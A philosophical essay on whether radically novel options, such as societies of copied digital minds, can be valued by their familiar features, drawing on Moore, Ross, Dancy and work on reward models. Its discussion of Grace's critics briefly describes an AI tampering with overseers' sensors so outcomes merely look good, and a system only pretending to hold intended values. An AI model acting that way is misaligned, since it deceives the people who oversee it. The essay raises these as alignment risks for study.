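# Whether radically novel options can be valued through their familiar features

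## What it means for a new option to decompose into familiar features

People usually judge an unfamiliar thing by its familiar features. A buyer can rate a house within minutes of first seeing it because the buyer already has opinions about size, location and price. Decision analysts have built formal methods on this habit, and moral philosophers have argued for more than a century about whether value in general works this way. Engineers who train AI systems on human ratings also rely on this habit, since those systems will have to handle cases that nobody rated. It is still an open question how far the method extends, and the question is hardest to answer for options that resemble nothing anyone has judged.

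A society of copied digital minds is such an option. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) describe what could happen if software minds can be conscious. Anyone with enough hardware could copy them exactly, and their number could grow exponentially until the hardware ran out. Operators could delete a mind when a newer edition appeared and replace it with a fully formed successor, so the society might contain very many short lives. The minds might also think thousands of times faster than humans. Suppose all the members are copies of one original, enjoy their lives and are close friends. Is this a good society? Is it better than a smaller one of varied people who live for eighty years?

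Part of the difficulty is factual, since no one knows whether the copies would feel anything. But even if we knew all such facts, the question of value would remain, and nobody has lived in such a society or has long experience of judging one. The obvious approach is to break the society down into familiar features. Shulman and Bostrom do this with friendship, which they suggest "might be boiled down to its basic constituents", such as loyalty, mutual understanding and a shared history. Digital minds could have more of each, and so perhaps more and deeper friendships than any human. But they also warn that many moral intuitions rest on assumptions about human nature that digital minds need not satisfy.

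### The vocabulary

An option is a state of affairs that someone could choose or bring about, and that can therefore be better or worse than another. A value-relevant feature, which decision analysts call an attribute, is a property of an option that affects how good it is. Features have levels. For example, a friendship can be absent, slight or deep. A combining rule takes the levels of all the features and returns the value of the whole option. To decompose an option is to describe it by features that, together with a known combining rule, determine its value.

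The simplest rule for combining features is additive. Each feature contributes the same amount whatever the other features are, and the option's value is the sum of these contributions. An interaction is the part of the value that depends on features occurring together and can't be expressed as a sum of separate contributions.

An option's value can be determined by its features, V = F(x₁, …, xₙ) for some rule F. This means only that two options with the same level of every feature are equally good. It is a far stronger claim that the value is the sum of the features' values, V = f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ). Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, give an example with two features, the kind of writing task and the conciseness of the text. Each task has a best degree of conciseness, which is higher for a summary than for creative writing. The two features together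 completely determine the value, but conciseness doesn't add a fixed amount to it, because the same brevity can improve a summary and spoil a story.

Coverage is the set of features, levels and combinations found among the cases people have already judged. Interpolation is prediction between those cases, and extrapolation is prediction beyond them. Someone who has rated flats of 50 and 90 square metres interpolates to rate a flat of 70 and extrapolates to rate one of 900. With several features the distinction is less clear, since an option can have a familiar level of every feature in a combination that nobody has judged.

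### A worked example

Take two features of a society, each absent (0) or present (1): its members enjoy their lives, and they are close friends. Suppose people have judged three of the four possible societies.

| Enjoyment | Friendship | Judged? | Value under an additive rule | Value if the pair adds 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | yes | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | yes | 4 | 4 |
| 0 | 1 | yes | 3 | 3 |
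| 1 | 1 | no | 7 | 12 |

Both rules match every judgment, but they disagree about the only society in question. They share the general form V = 4x + 3y + cxy, where c is the size of the interaction. In all three judged societies at least one feature is 0, so xy is 0 and any value of c fits. If c is −10, the society with both features scores −3, which is worse than having neither. Judging the same three societies more carefully would not help. Someone has to judge the fourth, or find a reason from elsewhere to believe a particular value of c. Additivity assumes that c is 0, which the judgments do not show.

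The example also shows that coverage depends on which features are listed. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) uses the term *uniform coverage* for data that sufficiently cover all the basis directions of the feature space. Roughly, this means the data include enough comparisons along every independent way in which options can differ. The three judged societies meet that standard if the list contains only enjoyment and friendship, but not if it also contains "enjoyment and friendship together".

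A learning algorithm that must produce a value will do so even when its training data don't determine the right one. Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, studied kernel models, which predict from a new case's similarity to the training cases. When inputs have two components, these models can learn a value specific to any pair in the training data. For a new pair, they can only add a separate contribution from each component. Such a model would therefore predict the same sum for the fourth society whether its true value is 7 or 12.

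### Four ways a decomposition can fail

A decomposition can fail because of an unobserved interaction, like the 5 in the table. Every feature is on the list and every level is familiar, but nobody has seen the features together. Judging the combination would fix this, but for a society of copies that may be impossible before the society exists.

A feature may also be missing from the list altogether. The members of every human society have been distinct individuals, with identical twins as the nearest exception, so "the members are exact copies of one another" has never affected a verdict and no one had reason to list it. Lists are incomplete even in ordinary life. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) describes a shopper who begins with sustainability, safety and beauty, goes on to price, reliability, bulk and support for the vendor, and can never finish. He adds that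 the weights would be hard to set and that the criteria may not combine additively. The criteria a shopper forgets seldom decide a purchase, but no one knows how much the forgotten features of a radically new option matter.

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer expects missing features to be normal once AI far exceeds human intelligence. He thinks such a system will have options to which human concepts are "an awkward fit at best". Nobody can give a direct example of an option beyond human concepts, so he imagines humans who serve ants. In one scenario, these humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they breed anteaters in farms and release them beside the colonies. The ants would hate this if they understood it, but they cannot grasp the idea of a farm. The analogy may overstate the human predicament, since people, unlike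 ants, can extend their vocabulary and can at least describe a society of copies.

Even an option that we can describe may have no obvious list of familiar features. In *Beyond the human training distribution*, Stuart Armstrong imagines an AI chief executive whose company makes semi-sentient teddy bears, partly from cloned human brain tissue. People who judge the scheme connect it to older cases and values, such as keeping pets, using human tissue, and the relation of master and servant. Armstrong thinks they generally do this sensibly, but that their verdict may depend on which analogy comes to mind early. If he is right, the choice of features depends partly on how someone happened to hear the story.

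An option can have only familiar features but have them in unfamiliar amounts. Shulman and Bostrom speculate that engineers could design digital minds capable of bliss that no human brain can reach. In the worked example, people gave enjoyment a value of 0 at level 0 and 4 at level 1. Level 10 is worth 40 if every unit counts the same, but still 4 if any positive amount is as good as any other. Assuming additivity doesn't settle this, because the contributions of different features can add up no matter how each one grows with its level. In the writing example, making a summary more concise improves it up to a point and then makes it worse, and a reader who had seen only long-winded summaries couldn't tell where that point lies.

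The last kind of failure occurs when past judgments cannot determine the separate weights. Suppose that enjoyment and friendship have always come together, so that people have judged only the society with neither, at 0, and the society with both, at 7. Even if the additive rule is correct and everyone knows it, the weights of enjoyment and friendship could be 4 and 3, 7 and 0, or 10 and −3. A society with enjoyment alone would then be worth 4, 7 or 10, and no number of further judgments of the two familiar societies would show which.

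Copied minds separate features in this way. Among humans, one more mind has always been one more person, so a judgment that a larger flourishing population is better could rest on the amount of experience or on the number of different people. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) tentatively propose that two runs of the same program produce "twice as much" conscious experience as one run. Even if they are right about the experience, it does not follow that the second run doubles the value. That depends on which of the two features people were responding to when they judged larger populations better, and human populations offer no case that separates the two.

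Someone who can produce the separating cases can repair this failure. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, studied robots that learn a task from human demonstrations. A person who teaches a robot to carry a mug of coffee may keep it well clear of the laptop but pay little attention to how near it comes to people. The robot's software uses the demonstrations to sort the features into those the person taught well, those left underspecified and those that are irrelevant. It then shows the person pairs of movements that differ in the underspecified features and asks which is better. In simulation this beat the standard method of choosing questions by up to 30.8 per cent when the robot could ask only a few. The method assumes a list of candidate features and an additive rule, and it needs pairs of options that the person can look at. For digital societies the pairs would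 have to be descriptions.

### Why it matters for AI trained on ordinary cases

Developers train language models partly with a reward model, which learns to score outputs from human or AI judgments. People compare two responses to the same prompt, and the reward model learns scores such that a larger gap means a higher chance that people prefer the higher-scored response. In the usual formula, a gap of 0 predicts an even split, and a gap of 2 predicts that about 88 per cent of judgments favour the higher-scored response. The developers then train the language model to produce responses that score well, including on prompts for which no one compared responses.

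Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give conditions under which one can estimate the verdict on an unrated text from the verdicts on rated texts with the same features. Among other conditions, the latent features must capture everything that affects the reward, and every combination of them must have some chance of appearing in the data. A radically novel option has a new combination of features, so this guarantee does not extend to it.

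Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Value Benchmark*, tested what language models predict when two features that have always appeared together are separated. They showed each model 5, 20 or 40 choices by an imaginary user who always preferred one pairing of value and style to another, such as an AI agent that avoids harm and speaks formally over one that is just and speaks informally. They then swapped the styles and had the model predict whether the user would follow the value or the style. Across nine models, the predictions followed the value in 30 per cent of cases, below the 50 per cent expected by chance. The models did no better with 40 examples than with 5, and explicitly telling them to go by the value raised the figure only to 33 per cent.

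The examples support both readings equally, so the 30 per cent figure measures which reading the models favour and is not an error rate in the ordinary sense. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that a perfect pairing is a worst case and that they put the examples in the prompt instead of training the models on them. The models date from 2024 and early 2025. Newer ones may favour the value, but examples of this kind still would not show which reading is right.

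People have shown their attitudes about only some of the outcomes they care about, and an AI can agree with them on all of those and still be wrong about the rest. The philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2025) calls this the value generalization problem in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*. The problem matters more as a system grows more capable, since software that picks the next song needs to be right about very few outcomes. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that a record of what people prefer, without their reasons, is unlikely to show how they would want their preferences extended to novel options.

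De Font-Reaulx is still optimistic. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin but is confident that the cousin does not want a scorpion in the bedroom, because the cousin presumably values health. In his formula, the value of an outcome is its intrinsic value plus the difference it makes to the chances of other things the person values. Inference from known values supplies the second term, which covers nearly all that matters about the scorpion and about most catastrophes. But much of the dispute about the copied society concerns the intrinsic term, which the inference takes as given.

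There are three competing views of what it means for a new option to decompose into familiar features. On the first, new options are new combinations of things people already value, so verdicts on the options follow from verdicts on their components. On the second, some wholes have a value that none of their parts has, and the philosopher G. E. Moore called such wholes organic unities. On the third, novelty separates features that people have only ever judged together, so people cannot tell from past verdicts which features mattered.

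## The view that new options are new combinations of familiar goods

The case for this view starts with how often people judge new things successfully. For example, they can predict what a stranger would think of a scorpion in the bedroom. De Font-Reaulx takes this as evidence about human values in general: "Our values have a rational generative structure that makes them predictable." He means that people can use their basic values and their beliefs about what causes what to judge outcomes they have never considered.

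To cover radically novel options, the argument needs four premises:

1. People value only a limited number of kinds of thing for their own sake.
2. A new option contains those things in new amounts and arrangements, and it contains nothing else that matters.
3. The rule that combines them into an overall value is the same for new options as for old ones.
4. Past judgments reveal enough of that rule to cover the new amounts and arrangements.

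If all of these are true, anyone who knows what a society of copies contains can work out how good it is. A fixed rule alone is not enough, as the example of the four societies showed, because we must also be able to learn the rule from past judgments.

### How complicated the combining rule can be

A more complicated rule for combining features takes more past judgments to determine. With ten features, each present or absent, there are 1,024 possible options. Suppose the option with no features has a value of 0. If the rule is additive, ten judgments determine it, one for each feature on its own, and the values of the other 1,013 options follow. If pairs of features can also interact, people must judge 45 more options, one for each pair. If the rule can be any function, every option needs its own judgment, so the value of a new combination can't be inferred from past judgments.

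The claim that value is some fixed function of the features is therefore hard to refute but of little use. Even someone who believes in Moore's organic unities can accept it, because a whole can differ in value from the sum of its parts and still have the same value whenever those parts are combined. An additive rule, on which a feature adds the same value wherever it appears, would be far more useful. But it looks false for the features people usually name, since brevity improves a summary and can spoil a story. The most defensible position is probably that features interact in only a few ways, which people already know.

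A defender of the additive rule has a good reply to the example of brevity. Readers value brevity because it saves time, and they also want to enjoy what they read. Shortening a summary saves time with little loss of enjoyment, while shortening a story may save as much time but lose most of the enjoyment. If we describe texts by time saved and enjoyment given, the interaction may disappear. Many other interactions might disappear in the same way if we describe options by the things people value for their own sake.

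### Inferring unobserved values from known ones

De Font-Reaulx's argument concerns this step from means to ends. His example is Miriam, who gets vaccinated against the flu. Suppose a program has to learn what she values by watching her. The standard method, inverse reinforcement learning, assigns a score, or reward, to each state of the world so that her behaviour makes sense. It might assign a high reward to being vaccinated in itself. That would explain her visit to the clinic, but it wouldn't show that she wants to avoid the flu, so the program couldn't predict what she would think of any other way of avoiding it.

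De Font-Reaulx proposes that the program also represent what Miriam believes about causes. She chose the vaccination, so she probably values being vaccinated. She believes that vaccination prevents flu, so she probably values it because she wants to avoid the flu. The program can also use that desire and her belief that vaccination helps to predict that she will probably get the shot.

Written out in full, his formula for the value of an outcome o, which may affect other outcomes x₁ to xₙ, is:

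V(o) = r(o) + Impact(o, x₁) + … + Impact(o, xₙ)

Here r(o) is the intrinsic value of o, and each impact is the expected value of one other outcome if o happens minus its expected value if o doesn't. Suppose that having the flu is worth −100 to Miriam and not having it is worth 0. She thinks her risk is 20 per cent without the vaccine and 5 per cent with it. Her expected value is −20 without it and −5 with it, so the impact is 15. If being vaccinated has an intrinsic value of 0, then V is 15. If she were already immune, V would be 0.

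Suppose someone invents a nasal implant that cuts the risk to 1 per cent. Nobody has ever judged such a thing, but the formula gives it a value of 19 for Miriam, provided that she believes the inventor and doesn't mind having an implant. This is the strongest evidence for the view, because it shows how old values can yield a verdict on something new. Unlike the predictions of music services, the formula doesn't depend on people having similar tastes.

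The inference assumes that she doesn't mind the implant, which is a claim about r(o). De Font-Reaulx likewise assumes that being vaccinated has no intrinsic value, which is reasonable for a vaccine. But setting r to 0 for every new outcome, including a society of copies, would assume that new options contain nothing else that matters, which is what the argument needs to prove.

The method can reach final values in a different sense, by finding ends that a person already has. In a passage that de Font-Reaulx quotes, David Hume describes a man who exercises to stay healthy and wants to be healthy because sickness is painful, but who can't say why he hates pain. A program could follow the same chain of reasons and discover that the man hates pain. This would reveal one of his ends, but not whether anything unfamiliar is also an end for him. De Font-Reaulx suggests that people have a basic capacity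 to evaluate experiences as positive or negative, and if we knew how it worked, we might predict its response to new experiences. But he says that the obvious candidate for what it responds to, pleasure and pain, has turned out to be empirically implausible, and he leaves the question open. Whether people can imagine new experiences well enough to evaluate them is a further dispute.

The formula also adds up the impacts, so if r is 0 it values the society with both enjoyment and friendship at 7. To get 12, someone has to list the pair as a further outcome and take its value of 5 from another source.

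Instrumental values also depend on beliefs, which can be false. De Font-Reaulx mentions a smoker who would stop if he knew what smoking does to his health, and asks whether an AI should go by what the smoker wants or what he would want if he knew. With digital minds, perhaps nobody has the relevant knowledge, so even the part of the formula that works best for scorpions and vaccines would give uncertain answers.

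### Ross's features that always count the same way

Filling in the intrinsic term requires a list of things that matter in themselves and a reason to think they matter in new cases too. *What Makes Right Acts Right?* (Ross 1930) provides the classic model. It is about which acts are right, not which states of affairs are good, but its account has the structure that the view needs.

Ross thought that an act usually has several morally significant characteristics, each of which counts for or against it. He called these considerations prima facie duties. An act has something in its favour if it keeps a promise, makes up for a past wrong, returns a favour, gives people the happiness they deserve, benefits others or improves one's own character or mind, and something against it if it harms someone. Suppose you have promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose, and on the way you could help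 the victims of an accident. You ought to help them because their need outweighs your promise, though the promise still counts.

Ross compares moral principles with those of geometry. A triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles whatever its area. Likewise, he thinks, the fact that an act keeps a promise counts in its favour whatever else is true of it. People learn this from cases, as they learn from matches and balls that two and two make four, and once they understand it they can see that it holds for any promise. Ross thought that such principles belong to "any possible universe in which there were moral agents at all". If he is right, they apply to societies of digital minds as much as to human ones, so a person who has only judged human promises already knows something about promises between copies of a digital mind. The later philosophers Jonathan Dancy and Shelly Kagan reject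 the assumption that a feature always makes the same contribution.

But Ross denied that the overall verdict on an act follows from the separate considerations. He wrote that "there is no principle by which we can draw the conclusion" that an act is right or wrong on the whole. He compared this to judging a poem, which can be beautiful in some respects and not in others, and said that nobody deduces its overall beauty from its particular beauties and defects. He thought that whether an act is right depends on its whole nature, and that our opinion about this is never more than probable.

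One of Ross's examples shows that identifying the separate considerations settles little. Suppose that keeping a promise to one person would produce 1,000 units of good for him, and breaking it would produce 1,001 units for someone else. Ross thinks the extra unit does not justify breaking the promise. He thinks a much greater difference might, but he doesn't say how great it would have to be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) reports that John Rawls called a theory of this kind, with no account of how to weigh its principles, "half a conception".

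If we know which features count for or against an option, but not how much, we can still make some comparisons. One society is better than another if it has more of every good feature and no more of any bad one. But such cases are rare. Ross thought that probably no act does good to anyone without harming someone else. A society of copies could have more enjoyment and friendship than ours but less variety and shorter lives, and to compare the two we would need to know how much each feature counts.

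It can also be unclear whether a familiar feature is present. Ross holds that a promise creates a relation to one particular person. Suppose someone promises to look after a friend, and an operator then makes a thousand copies of the person who promised. Perhaps every copy owes the friend care, or perhaps only the original does. Being certain that promises always count doesn't settle this, because we could still be unsure whether the copies have made one.

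The later literature on Ross includes an example of a known interaction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Phillips thinks that duties such as gratitude intensify reasons that people already have. Everyone has a reason to benefit others, and gratitude strengthens that reason when the other person is their benefactor. Suppose a benefit of 10 units counts as 10 for a stranger and 15 for a benefactor. If there is no benefit to give, gratitude adds nothing. An additive rule would wrongly add 5 in that case too, but a rule with one interaction between benefit and gratitude gets every case right. If most interactions were this simple and familiar, they would pose little problem for the view.

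### Short lists of basic goods

Ross also listed four things as good in themselves: virtue, knowledge, justice and pleasure. In his later *Foundations of Ethics* he replaced knowledge with intellectual and aesthetic activities and counted only the pleasure of others. His main opponents, the ideal utilitarians, thought that the right act is the one that produces the most good, and also believed in several basic goods. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some of them want to add items such as keeping promises, expressing gratitude and compensating for past wrongs to Ross's list. The disagreement is over a handful of entries, and nobody in this debate proposes hundreds of basic goods.

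That is some evidence that the stock is limited, but I would not call it strong. Ross and his early opponents were British contemporaries thinking about human lives, so their agreement can't show that nothing else would matter in a life unlike any of ours. Ross accepted that new circumstances might lead people to recognise a new duty, although he expected the basic principles to be few and very general.

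The lists are also less simple than they look. Ross took justice to mean happiness in proportion to virtue, so one of his four goods is a relation between two of the others. In the terms of the worked example, he listed an interaction as a separate good. This is a legitimate way to handle a known interaction, but it doesn't show that there are no unknown ones.

Ross's ranking of the goods shows what can happen when familiar goods come in new amounts. He thought that virtue was infinitely better than pleasure, so that no amount of pleasure equals any amount of virtue. This implies that a world with a great deal of pain is better than a world with a great deal of pleasure if the second contains one more minor sin. The encyclopedia's author finds this hard to believe, though in ordinary life Ross's view might seem to mean only that virtue matters a lot. Digital minds capable of extreme bliss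 would make such comparisons a practical matter, and a person who had agreed with Ross about every choice they had ever faced could still disagree with him about these.

Biology gives another reason to expect a limited stock. Heylighen traces values to the need of living things to survive, grow and reproduce. Evolution has given animals internal stand-ins for natural selection, such as the bitter taste that makes an animal spit out a berry before the berry can poison it. If all human values came from a few such needs, the shopper's endless criteria might be means to a few ends. But we can't infer what people now value something for from how they came to value it. People may have evolved to enjoy friendship because it helped them survive, and still want friends for their own sake when their survival is not in question. A few evolutionary causes could therefore have produced many final values.

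### How wrong a learned rule can be

Even if the stock of goods is small, someone has to learn what they are and how to weigh them, and will probably get this slightly wrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued in 2009 that small mistakes could be disastrous because value is fragile. Leave out the human dislike of boredom, for example, and the best possible future might consist of one perfect moment repeated again and again. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, doubts that a system that learns from examples is likely to make this kind of mistake. If Grace is right, a learned decomposition could be good enough without being exact.

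Grace compares values with faces. A face without a nose doesn't look human, but that doesn't mean programs trained on photographs leave out noses. A child drawing a face from memory might leave out the nose, just as a person writing down human values from memory might leave out boredom. The generated faces Grace had seen were almost all normal, apart from one made of neon green goo. If she is right, a trained model could pick up features that nobody thought to list, which would help with the problem of missing features.

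Grace also argues that human values span a range, since people would probably still differ somewhat after any amount of reflection, and even one person might reach different conclusions depending on how the reflection went. If an AI's values fell within this range, having it in charge would be no worse, in expectation, than having some other human in charge. The question is then how large the gap is between the AI's learned values and the intended ones, and how large it can safely be. She expects the gap to be small and to shrink with more data, unless training accidentally produces a system that only pretends to have the intended values.

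Critics of the essay accept part of this, namely that errors do little harm if they are small for every option. If the learned value of every option is within ε of its true value, the system overrates the option it chooses by at most ε and underrates the best option by at most ε. It therefore loses at most 2ε by choosing the option that looks best.

The critics object that a model can be nearly perfect on ordinary cases and badly wrong on others. They imagine a system that tampers with the sensors people use to check on it, so that everything looks fine when it isn't. If people rate outcomes by how they look, training doesn't teach the system to value a good outcome above a faked one. The critics also reject the comparison with faces, because a program that generates typical faces imitates examples, while a system that looks for the best option searches for the highest score. Searching for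 the image that a face detector scores highest doesn't produce a face.

I think this objection succeeds for radically novel options, although it doesn't show that learned values must be catastrophic. In the worked example, the gap between the two rules is 0 on every case that anyone could have used to measure it and 5 on the only case in question, so Grace's remedy of more data would not shrink it. Later discussion of fragility has added that the damage depends on how hard a system searches. Two similar sets of values will often lead to much the same choice among ordinary options, but to different choices when a system looks for extreme ones. This is more reassuring about an AI that helps to plan a hospital than about one that designs new kinds of minds.

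### What the view predicts

Suppose people settled every factual question about a society of copies and agreed on how much of each familiar good it contained. If the view is right, any remaining disagreement is about weights or known interactions, and they could settle it by thinking about ordinary lives. Visiting or living in the society might correct factual mistakes, but it would not reveal a value they could not have calculated beforehand. Someone who believes in organic unities thinks it might reveal such a value, because the whole could be better or worse than its familiar parts and their known interactions imply.

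On the additive version, a change also has the same value everywhere. If making people close friends improves a human society by 3, it improves an otherwise similar society of copies by 3. The version with known interactions allows the two figures to differ, but only because of an interaction people have already met in familiar cases. A believer in organic unities allows them to differ even if no familiar case could have revealed the reason.

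The view also implies that two consistent people who agree about the facts and about every ordinary case must agree about the copies. Those who think that novel options can separate features that ordinarily go together deny this. One person might have cared all along about the amount of happy experience, and the other about the number of different people. They could have agreed about every human population and still disagree about the copies.

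## The view that wholes have value their parts lack

In the worked example, a society whose members enjoy their lives and are close friends might be worth 12, although enjoyment alone is worth 4 and friendship alone is worth 3. G. E. Moore thought that surpluses like this were real and that nobody could calculate them from the parts. In *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), he wrote that there is "no regular proportion" between the value of such a whole and the total value of its parts. He called such wholes organic.

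### What Moore claimed

Moore's principle is about intrinsic value, the value a thing has in itself and not because of its effects. A medicine can be a good means for one patient and a bad one for another, but Moore thought that anything good in itself in one case is good in itself in every case. He therefore held that a part has the same intrinsic value inside a whole as outside it. On his view, if the whole has more value than its parts combined, the extra value belongs to the whole, and the parts have not become more valuable.

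Moore's main example is a person looking at something beautiful. He thought that being conscious of a beautiful object has great value, that the object has little or none if nobody sees it, and that being conscious of something dull may have hardly any. Suppose the object alone is worth 1 and consciousness of it is worth 20. If consciousness added a fixed amount, it would have to add 19, so staring at a blank wall would be worth about 19. Moore thought this was clearly wrong and concluded that the 20 was not the sum of the values of the parts.

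He was certain that two good things, or a good thing and an indifferent one, can form a whole worth far more than its parts, and that two bad things can form a whole far worse than its parts. He was less sure that adding something bad could ever improve a whole, but he thought it possible.

Punishment is Moore's example of this last possibility. *Organic Unities*, a short reference article, explains that both a person's wickedness and the suffering of being punished for it are bad, but Moore thought that the two together could be less bad than the wickedness alone. If the wickedness is worth −10 and the suffering −4, the sum is −14, but the whole might be worth −8. An additive rule would then get both the size and the direction of the change wrong, since it implies that punishment makes things worse by 4 when it makes them better by 2. People who reject retribution will reject this example,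 but one correct example is enough to establish Moore's principle.

Moore also thought that something neither good nor bad in itself can be an essential part of a valuable whole. He distinguished such a part from a means. A brush is a means to a painting, and if the laws of nature were different, the same painting might exist without any brush. But it could not exist without its patches of colour, even if no patch has value alone. A list of the things people value for their own sake would leave the patches out, and so would miss something the painting's value depends on. The distinctness of people may be a similar case. Few people think it good in itself that two people are distinct, but friendship might be valuable only between distinct people. If so, a thousand copies of one person could have loyalty, mutual understanding and a shared history and still lack what makes friendship good.

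Derek Parfit, Susan Wolf and Shelly Kagan have defended theories on which what is good for a person is a whole that combines pleasure with an achievement such as knowledge, rather than either one alone. *On 'Hybrid' Theories of Personal Good* (Hurka, 2019) describes these theories as applications of Moore's principle. Some philosophers also think that a life of varied days is better than a life of identical days, even if each day is equally good. Critics reply that people may value variety only because it prevents boredom. If so, a society of identical minds that never got bored would be no worse for its sameness.

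### Judging a whole by itself

Moore tried to find out what has intrinsic value by asking which things we would judge good if they existed "by themselves, in absolute isolation". Zimmerman (2015), in *On the Nature, Existence and Significance of Organic Unities*, discusses Noah Lemos's objection that nothing can exist entirely by itself. John's pleasure, for example, can't exist without John. Lemos and Zimmerman think Moore should have asked us to isolate things only in thought, by considering a state such as John's pleasure while ignoring its causes, its effects and anything else connected with it.

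Zimmerman uses the example of John, who is pleased that Mary is in pain. He assumes that this state is bad and, for illustration, gives it a value of −10. If John's being pleased is worth +5 and no other part has any value, the whole must itself contribute −15. In Moore's terms, the state's value *on the whole* is −10, which is the sum of its value *as a whole*, −15, and the values of its parts.

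We can work out the −15 only because we already have the −10. Moore's formula therefore lets us calculate the surplus in a whole that someone has judged, but not predict the surplus in a new one. It does allow that people might judge a new whole directly. They can consider a description of a society of copies and ask whether it would be good without having lived in one.

This makes Moore's view less pessimistic about new options than it first seems, but the method can't be applied to an option that nobody can conceive of, as in Conitzer's analogy of humans who farm anteaters on behalf of ants. Even when people can conceive of an option, they may fail to isolate it. For example, someone who thinks about a society of copies may also think about the operator who can delete them, and judge the society worse for that reason.

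### Whether the parts change their value

In *Two Kinds of Organic Unity*, Hurka (1998) distinguishes two ways to describe what goes wrong with malicious pleasure, which he calls the holistic and conditionality readings of Moore's principle. On the holistic reading, which was Moore's own, the parts keep their values and the whole adds a further value. On the conditionality reading, which Christine Korsgaard has defended, the parts themselves can change value when they enter a whole, so nothing needs to be added. Suppose that pleasure is normally worth +5, that another person's pain is worth −5, and that pleasure at the pain makes the total −10.

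| | Pleasure | Pain | Added by the whole | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holistic reading | +5 | −5 | −10 | −10 |
| Conditionality reading | −5 | −5 | 0 | −10 |

Hurka shows that the two readings can always give the same overall value. If the total differs from the sum of the parts, the holistic reading can add the difference as value of the whole, and the conditionality reading can add it to the value of one of the parts. So a judgment about the overall value of a whole can never show which reading is right.

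It can't show which part has changed either. We could say the pleasure is still worth +5 and the pain is now worth −15 because someone enjoyed it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Atomism/Holism about Value* attributes this problem to the philosopher Campbell Brown, who asks why the pleasure should become bad rather than the pain becoming worse. Moore doesn't have to answer this, because he thinks the extra badness belongs to the pleasure and pain together.

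The readings might still seem to have different implications. Suppose John's pleasure doubles from 5 to 10 while Mary's pain stays the same. If the whole still adds −10, the total is 10 − 5 − 10 = −5, so John's extra pleasure has improved the situation. If the pleasure counts against the situation by its full amount, the total is −10 − 5 = −15, so his extra pleasure has made it worse.

But neither reading implies its prediction. A holist can say that the whole adds −2 for every unit of pleasure, which makes the addition −20 and the total −15. A defender of the conditionality reading can say that malicious pleasure is worth −5 however intense it is, which keeps the total at −10. The prediction depends on how the interaction grows, which people have to learn from further cases or assume. Hurka thinks one reading sometimes expresses a particular view better than the other, so the choice of reading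 may influence which assumption seems natural. That is a reason to be careful about extending a judgment about ordinary malice to a mind with vastly greater pleasures.

### Dancy's holism about values and reasons

In *Are there organic unities?*, Dancy (2003) argues that intrinsic value itself varies with context. His argument relies on an essential link between values and reasons. Starting with reasons helps, because it is easier to see how their force can change.

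Zimmerman discusses an example that Lemos gives about belief. If a ball looks red to you, that is a reason to believe it is red. But if you learn that you have an eye disorder that makes red things look green and green things look red, the same appearance becomes a reason to believe that the ball is not red. A reason that is outweighed, by contrast, is still a reason. Suppose that 26 of the 50 people in a room are Democrats, which is a slight reason to think that John, who is in the room, is one. You then learn that John voted for a measure, and that 99 of the 100 people who voted for it are not Democrats. The first fact is still a slight reason to think he is a Democrat, but the second is a much stronger reason to think he isn't. In the case of the ball, its looking red is no longer any reason to believe it is red.

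Holists about reasons think that this can happen to any consideration, including moral ones. If things are valuable to the extent that there are reasons to favour them, their value should change in the same way. Moore's view fits awkwardly with this link between value and reasons, because he held that a thing's existence can be far more desirable in one setting than in another even though its own value is the same in both. We would then have more reason to want the thing in the first setting, though it would be no more valuable there.

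Holism is a more direct threat than Moore's principle to the idea that familiar features always count the same way. Ross thought that keeping a promise counts in favour of an act in any possible universe with moral agents. If Dancy is right, keeping a promise may count for nothing among copies, even though it has counted in favour of acts among humans.

Brown defends Moore in *Two kinds of holism about values* (2007). He thinks absurd consequences follow if the value of a whole is the sum of the values of its parts and each part has the same value everywhere, so at least one of these assumptions must be false. Moore rejects the first and Dancy the second. Brown sides with Moore because fixed values are simpler and because he thinks they preserve the link between values and reasons that Dancy accepts. Since the link would then fit Moore's view too, it is weak evidence about which of them is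 right.

The dispute affects what someone can learn by judging a feature on its own. On Moore's view, if enjoyment on its own is worth 4, it is still worth 4 in the society of copies, and only the surplus is unknown. On Dancy's view, enjoyment may not be worth 4 there. But since Moore sets no limit on the size of the surplus, someone who accepts his view doesn't know the total either.

### Arguments from pairs of cases

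Philosophers often test whether a feature matters by comparing two cases that differ only in that feature. Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, describes an example from James Rachels. One man drowns his young cousin. Another man plans to do the same, but finds his cousin already drowning and lets him die. Rachels thinks the two men behave equally badly. He concludes that the bare difference between killing and letting die never matters morally, and so can't make active euthanasia worse than passive euthanasia.

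Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, calls these contrast arguments. According to Brown, Kagan thinks they covertly assume that value is additive. A pair of cases shows what killing contributes when combined with the other features of those cases, but it shows what killing contributes everywhere only if that contribution doesn't depend on the other features.

A case that Brown takes from the philosopher Graham Oddie shows how this can go wrong. On a view inspired by Kant, it is better for a virtuous person to be happy than unhappy, and better for a vicious person to be unhappy than happy. Brown gives the four possibilities these values:

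| | Happy | Unhappy |
|---|---|---|
| Virtuous | 6 | 4 |
| Vicious | 0 | 2 |

Someone who compares only virtuous people will conclude that happiness adds 2, while someone who compares only vicious people will conclude that it subtracts 2. Averaging the two results gives zero, even though happiness makes a difference in both cases.

Without additivity, one pair of cases gives much less information. With ten features that are each present or absent, 512 pairs of options differ only in a given feature. If the rule for combining features can be anything, each pair shows that feature's effect only for one combination of the other nine features.

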